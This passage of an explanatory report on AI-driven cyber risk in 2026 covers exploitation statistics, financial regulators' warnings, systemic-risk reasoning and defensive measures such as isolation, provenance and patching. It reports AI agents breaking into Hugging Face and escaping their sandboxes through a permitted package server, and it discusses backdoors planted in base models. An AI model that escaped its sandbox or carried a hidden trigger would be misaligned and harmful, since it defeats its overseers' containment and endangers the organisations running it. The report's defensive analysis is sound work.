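Exploitation increased by about two-thirds per month, and exploitation of high-risk flaws roughly quadrupled. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers, who attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning known flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

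The counts support this only in part. The Google Threat Intelligence Group had earlier recorded 90 zero-days for 2025, which leaves 37 other exploited flaws. An average of 11 a month implies about 88 zero-days in the first eight months of 2026, which leaves about 53 other flaws. If these counts cover the same vulnerabilities, exploitation of known flaws rose from about 3 a month to nearly 7, while zero-days rose from 7.5 to 11. Exploitation of known flaws grew faster in proportion, but each group accounts for about half of the total increase.

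Much of the rise in zero-days also happened in one month. Markovic reports that Google counted 22 in August. The other seven months must have averaged a little over nine, not far above the 2025 level. August could be the start of a steeper trend or just a bad month.

The data don't show how much of this AI caused. Google's researchers write only that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to use AI on patches and published flaws. Half of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others, but the researchers think this largely reflects where security teams point their tools. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, the security company VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026, flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely than others to be exploited. This doesn't contradict Google's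 figures, because attackers can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person discovered.

Google's figures have other gaps. They include only detected attacks, and attackers had little time to exploit flaws from July and August. CVE entries have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE. The growth in disclosures is also uneven, since many of them concern a few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink.

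The biggest limitation for assessing systemic risk is that Google counted exploited flaws, not victims. Each flaw might have affected one company or ten thousand. A flaw in a single widely shared component would add only one to the count, but exploiting it could be more dangerous than exploiting all 141 of these flaws.

### Warnings from the financial authorities

The European Systemic Risk Board adopted a formal warning on 25 June 2026 that described AI models with advanced hacking skills as a source of systemic risk. The Bank of England followed on 7 July with its half-yearly report on financial stability. In late August, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies.

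The European Systemic Risk Board relies mainly on The Last Ones, the British test on a simulated company network, for evidence that models can attack. The board notes that models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, while the newest could complete every step. It acknowledges in a footnote that there are "limited data on the real-world application" of these models.

In the board's judgement, attackers will have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, but defenders will benefit more in the long run. It attributes the early advantage to banks having to test changes, wait for suppliers and maintain old systems, which attackers don't have to do. That reasoning is plausible, but the board does not measure the advantage or say when it will end.

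The Bank of England is more cautious about who will benefit. It thinks the outcome depends on how much the models improve, how soon attackers get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt. It considers three scenarios. In the most favourable one, defenders stay ahead and the main burden is constant patching. In the middle one, large banks protect themselves well, but trouble at a shared supplier or in another sector, such as telecoms, disrupts many of them at once. A supplier that switches off a service as a precaution could have the same effect. In the worst case, known but unrepaired flaws pile up until attackers can exploit the same ones at many firms.

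The Bank also stresses that the British tests had no active defenders, so they do not show that a model can reliably break into a well-defended bank. In July, Bailey wrote that people seemed to have used the strongest models mainly for defence, and that access to them was restricted. But by the end of November, several governments had reported break-ins by AI agents, some at infrastructure operators. The tests still did not show whether models could overcome active defenders, since the harder network that OpenAI's models took over had no defenders either.

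In a survey by the Bank, 82% of respondents named cyberattacks among the five biggest risks to the British financial system. The Bank conducted the survey before developers announced the latest models, so the responses reflect a long-standing worry rather than a reaction to new AI capabilities.

The Financial Stability Board's letter contains the least evidence and matters mainly as a sign of how seriously the authorities take the risk. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, notes that it is two pages long, and the board's own summary, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), gives no incidents or measurements. Bailey, who chairs the board and wrote the letter, calls the effect of AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI models. He also worries that attacks could undermine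 confidence in markets generally, especially because finance depends on a few technology suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

The agreement among the three bodies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bailey leads two of them and his letter repeats the Bank's phrase about the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. The European board and the Bank also rely on the same British tests. The three bodies know a great deal about how banks depend on each other and on common suppliers, so their account of how a failure would spread deserves more weight than their forecasts about AI.

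### Evidence against an imminent crisis

No AI-run attack is publicly known to have disrupted a whole sector. The successful attacks on Swiss infrastructure operators caused no major disruption, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face released no tampered models or packages. The European board says most past cyber incidents in finance affected single institutions and left the wider system working.

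This record is reassuring about frequent, moderate attacks but is much weaker evidence about rare, large ones. In the example with about 8 victims in most years and 231 in one year out of a hundred, an observer would have a 90% chance of seeing ten ordinary years in a row. Reported cases of AI agents carrying out attack work go back only to 2025. A thief who wants a ransom also has a reason to avoid a systemic failure, because collecting it requires working payment systems, but a hostile state might not care.

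Defenders have the same tools, and so far have had some advantages in using them. They can give a model their complete source code and ask its maker for special access. Once users install a patch, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw it fixes. Mozilla's 423 repairs are consistent with two possibilities. If most programs contain a limited number of serious flaws that AI can find, the surge of patches could be temporary and leave software much safer. If developers add new flaws as quickly as AI finds the old ones, the surge will continue.

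An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, so defenders have to be thorough. They also depend on others to install their fixes. Open-weight models could reduce the defenders' lead, since the Bank of England cites evidence that these models are only four to eight months behind the best restricted ones. If that gap holds, open-weight models would match the April 2026 abilities of Claude Mythos Preview between August and December of that year.

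Differences between firms' systems also limit how far an attack can spread. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed only Windows machines that ran its software. If the 1,000 firms are divided equally among four products, and each product has an independent 1% chance per year of a failure that disables all its users, the expected number of firms disabled per year is still 10. But the chance that all 1,000 are disabled in the same year drops from 1% to one in 100 million, and the standard deviation falls from about 99 to about 50.

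Using four products instead of one raises the chance that at least one fails from 1% to 3.9%. Failures that affect 250 firms would be more frequent, but all 1,000 firms would almost never fail at once. This is an improvement if the surviving firms can take over the work of the others, as most shops and many banks can, but it makes things worse if a single process needs all four products, since any one failure would then stop the whole process.

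The four products may also be less independent than they look. Two model servers from different makers can both rely on PyTorch, and a flaw in PyTorch would affect both. The European Systemic Risk Board points to a similar problem in finance. EU rules require most financial institutions to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source packages inside their products.

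### How far the case for finance applies to AI software

Many organisations run the same few learning frameworks and model servers, so a single flaw can expose many of them. Markovic reports that Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Half of the 2026 disclosures concern frameworks for coordinating AI agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Another 212 concern programs such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, and nearly a quarter of those result from either a missing login or a flaw that lets an attacker send requests through the server. As with other CVE counts, part of the increase may be due to people looking more closely for flaws.

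The argument about confidence applies much less to model servers. In a bank run, customers who wait may lose their savings, so each withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw. People who keep using a model server after bad news may suffer a break-in, but they are no worse off because other users left first.

For now, AI software is also easier to do without than a payment system. If an attack disabled every copy of vLLM for a day, the parcel company's staff could answer customers themselves, though slowly, and parcels would still arrive. The more lasting harm would probably come from stolen data and keys. AI software would become harder to do without if companies let AI agents run deliveries, payments or hospital schedules and no longer had enough staff to take over.

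Problems with AI software could become systemic through the financial sector. The Bank of England notes that banks may come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and repair their vulnerabilities. If one of those companies' services stopped working during a wave of attacks, many banks would lose part of their defence. A bank that sends its requests through a compromised gateway would have a similar problem, and would also expose its keys.

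Model backdoors could be harder to contain than the software flaws the financial authorities discuss. If someone planted a backdoor in a popular base model, every unchanged copy would respond to the same trigger, and so might many models fine-tuned from it. The failures could be almost perfectly correlated. Developers would have to find a clean model, fine-tune it and test it rather than install a patch, and this could take weeks for each application. No such attack is publicly known.

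## Measures that limit damage and spread

A company that cannot prevent every break-in can still limit what an intruder reaches and shorten the time its staff need to find and close the opening. The measures below work against many kinds of attack, but each has drawbacks and gives only partial protection.

### Isolating the machines that train and serve models

Isolation means running a program where it can reach only the files, networks and passwords it needs. The parcel company could open downloaded models on a machine with no passwords and no internet connection, train on a second machine, and put the model server on a third that accepts requests only from the company's own application. Code in a malicious pickle file would still run on the first machine, but it would have little to steal and no direct way to send data out.

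Companies usually separate programs with containers or virtual machines. Containers share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes escape harder but uses more memory. Neither barrier is perfect. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its models have found in open-source software, including one in runc, which starts containers, and one in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The runc flaw let a malicious container image write to files on the machine running it.

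The evidence for isolation comes from incidents rather than controlled comparisons. At Hugging Face, a server that read strangers' datasets also had access to keys for production systems, so OpenAI's agents needed only one uploaded file to get those keys. Although the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, they got out through the package server they were allowed to use. Every permitted connection is a possible way out, but blocking more of them slows ordinary work.

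Isolation also does not stop a model from misusing a tool it is supposed to have. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. The parcel company could let its assistant approve refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to an employee. That limit would reduce the losses from the contractor's backdoor even if nobody found the trigger.

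Staff also have to cut off a compromised machine before the attacker moves to another, which happened within minutes at the internet provider. In a joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury therefore suggest that British financial firms consider automated defences that work at a speed comparable to that of AI-driven attacks. However, an automatic rule could disconnect a healthy payment server and cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

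The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) treats the scope of the damage from a breach, or its "blast radius", as the critical concern for financial stability. Isolation reduces the number of further failures each break-in causes, even if attackers get in just as often.

### Inventories and records of origin

A software bill of materials lists every package in a product and its version. For an AI system, it should also cover the base model, the fine-tuning data and the chat template. When someone publishes a flaw, staff can search the list instead of every machine. This would have saved many companies time during Log4Shell.

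The list has to include the packages that other packages depend on. The fix in vLLM for the malicious model files discussed earlier failed with older versions of PyTorch, so anyone who had listed only vLLM would have wrongly appeared safe from those files.

A company can run the newest release of a project, check it against an accurate inventory and still be vulnerable. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses "backport gaps", in which developers have fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version they have released. Attackers can read the fix in the public code. Nisimi searches for these gaps, which used to be very hard but is now easy.

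A signed record of a model's origin lets users check where its files came from. The maker lists the files' hashes and the base model, training code and data used, then signs the list. Whoever imitated an OpenAI release on Hugging Face could copy OpenAI's description but could not have forged OpenAI's signature. A signature would have protected only users who expected one and checked it. Hashing the files takes little computing time. At 500 megabytes a second, a 14-gigabyte model takes 28 seconds.

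Quantising a model changes its bytes, so the maker's signature no longer matches the GGUF file that a volunteer publishes. The volunteer would have to sign a second record that names the original files and the conversion program. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the hashes, as long as the program produces identical output each time.

Few users could repeat the original training to check the first record, so they have to rely on the maker's account of what data went in. Even an honest maker may not know that some of the data was poisoned. A valid signature cannot show that the data was clean, just as it did not show that LiteLLM's malicious release was unsafe.

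### Patching quickly without spreading bad updates

Developers often keep a flaw secret under an embargo until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes now protect users less because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster.

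The developers of curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, brought a release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October 2026, after a report of one significant flaw, according to its lead developer (Stenberg, 2026). The same release was to fix 21 less serious flaws.

A company that rushes to install updates is more likely to install a faulty one, like CrowdStrike's, or a tampered one, like LiteLLM's. A staged rollout reduces the risk from faulty updates. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of all of them. Waiting an hour would probably have been enough, because the machines failed almost at once. Staging helps less against tampering, since a program that quietly copies passwords may go unnoticed for weeks.

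Some protections don't depend on updates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) advises companies to test and install patches faster, and also to tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs. These last three steps cannot repair a flaw in a service that has to accept requests from strangers.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Defenders can also use AI to remove flaws before attackers find them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in a contest that ended in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and the average task cost about $152. They also found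 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches.

Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) noted that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

The numbers were far larger in 2026. Anthropic scanned open-source projects with its own models, while OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits ran a programme called Patch the Planet. The programme pairs security researchers with projects to reduce the maintainers' work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* reports results from 70 codebases, including many flaws in vLLM. Several of these flaws let a request's settings expand a small image into an enormous tensor.

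| Programme | Flaws reported to maintainers | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

These shares can't be used to rank the two programmes, because both keep adding reports and there has been little time to fix the recent ones. Counting another 213 fixes that were waiting for acceptance, about a third of Patch the Planet's reports had a fix.

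Anthropic's backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, it reported about 21 flaws a day. Even if all 629 repairs it counted were made in that period, that would be fewer than four a day. The count may be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also had a much longer list of candidate flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidates.

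The firms judged 94% of the suspected flaws they checked to be real. That figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how much useful work the scans produced. Delay also wastes effort. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### The people who have to check the reports

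In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl developer Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days. The repair is usually quick. The curl project receives more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. If each took six hours to assess, assessment alone would take at least 42 hours a week.

In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg counts five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three findings that were not bugs and one that was completely wrong. The AI had therefore found a fault in the code in 41 cases but had misjudged its importance for security in most of them. Maintainers spend time separating vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which requires them to understand how people use the program.

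In a Linux Foundation survey, large projects suffered most from low-quality AI contributions, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). At curl, by contrast, invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring of 2026. Accurate reports are harder work because Stenberg and the other developers cannot responsibly ignore them.

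One remedy is for people who find bugs with AI to do more of the checking before they send a report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans that attached a separately reviewed patch to each finding. Maintainers received the reports in order of priority, based on how people actually run the software.

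Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, doubts that outsiders can help much with this, because a maintainer who does not already trust the sender has to check the report again. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks projects should run the analysis themselves whenever they build their software. Projects would still need people to judge the results, and Stenberg wants companies that use curl to pay for those people.

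### Early access to the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, so that the makers of widely used software could fix flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability. In the first weeks, these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

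Smaller projects could be left waiting for access. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl and signed the contract, but the access never came. Eventually someone else scanned curl with the model and sent the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's developers accepted only one, which was of low severity. The delay probably did curl little harm, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, but it could have done more harm to a less tested project.

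Safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found when providers blocked their analysis of the attack. Anthropic now exempts verified security professionals from some of these restrictions. Verification takes time, so a company would benefit from applying before an intrusion.

Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can help, because anyone can run them without the developer's safeguards. Rescorla writes that the best Chinese models have historically lagged by six months to a year, somewhat longer than the Bank of England's estimate for open-weight models. But he also notes measurements in which two recent models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were competitive on some tasks. Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical and that policy should focus on reducing the harm.

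By 2 November, almost seven months after the restricted release, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The head start therefore did more for companies that could fix their own code than for open-source projects, which often had too few people to use it.

### Guidance and binding rules

Companies have weaker reasons to pay for security than society does. Suppose a measure costs $150,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach by ten percentage points. If a breach would cost the company $1 million and its customers and suppliers another $4 million, the measure saves all of them together an average of $500,000 a year, but the company's share is only $100,000, so it loses money by buying the measure. The IMF cites such limited private incentives as one reason for governments and businesses to act together.

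In September 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published a non-binding Bulletin on frontier AI and cyber risk. It considers how AI changes the abilities and incentives of attackers and defenders, and which public policy responses could support financial stability. The Bulletin argues for looking beyond individual banks because they depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software, so a large improvement in attackers' abilities could harm far more than one institution.

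The British joint statement is also guidance for financial firms, which are expected to keep track of outside software and services, repair flaws at scale, restrict access and recover quickly. The GRC Report's *UK Regulators Warn Frontier AI Is Accelerating Cyber Threats Against Financial Firms* notes that it introduces no new rules. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FCA, a financial regulator, told firms in a later review to expect bottlenecks in checking flaws, testing patches and installing them. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from several countries support, gives similar non-binding advice on AI supply chains.

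Binding duties come from other laws, most of which predate these warnings.

| | Developers of advanced models | Critical firms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, protect them and their hardware, and report serious incidents. | The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to manage technology risks, keep a register of suppliers and report major incidents. The NIS2 directive covers other critical sectors. |
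| UK | The government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. | Banks must keep important services within set limits of disruption. Operators of essential services must take proportionate security measures. |
| US | California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents. | Banks must notify their federal regulator of serious incidents within 36 hours. |

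The AI Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the makers of software and connected devices. Since September 2026, they have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must also keep an inventory of components, but it only has to list top-level dependencies. The inventory for a product that uses vLLM directly could therefore leave out PyTorch, which determined whether vLLM's fix worked.

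The act largely exempts volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose, which spares people who are already overworked. It makes companies that sell products built on the volunteers' code responsible for those products, but does not require them to pay the volunteers.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Rescorla thinks the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Valsorda questions this, arguing that attackers who use AI to search for flaws probably have the same trouble as maintainers in telling which findings are real.

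Checking findings is more work for a maintainer than for an attacker, though, because the maintainer has to check every one, while the attacker can stop at the first useful one. In curl's batch of 45 findings, five of which were vulnerabilities, someone checking in random order would reach the first vulnerability after about eight findings on average, or (45 + 1)/(5 + 1). The attacker's actual advantage is smaller, because most vulnerabilities in curl are minor and would not be enough for a break-in.

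The best evidence that AI can help defenders comes from organisations that repair their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic says the pace is faster mainly because these companies don't have to wait for volunteers.

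The strongest evidence that attackers gain more from AI is the backlog of flaws in open-source software, together with the rise in exploited flaws that Google counted in 2026. The European Systemic Risk Board considers the available evidence broadly consistent in showing that AI can find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious. Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so this ability alone does not determine which side gains more.

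The damage from a vulnerability depends heavily on how quickly a fix reaches affected machines. Mozilla can write a fix and send it to Firefox users itself. curl's developers can publish a fix within days, but curl also runs in cars, televisions and printers, whose manufacturers each have to deliver the new version to their own customers.
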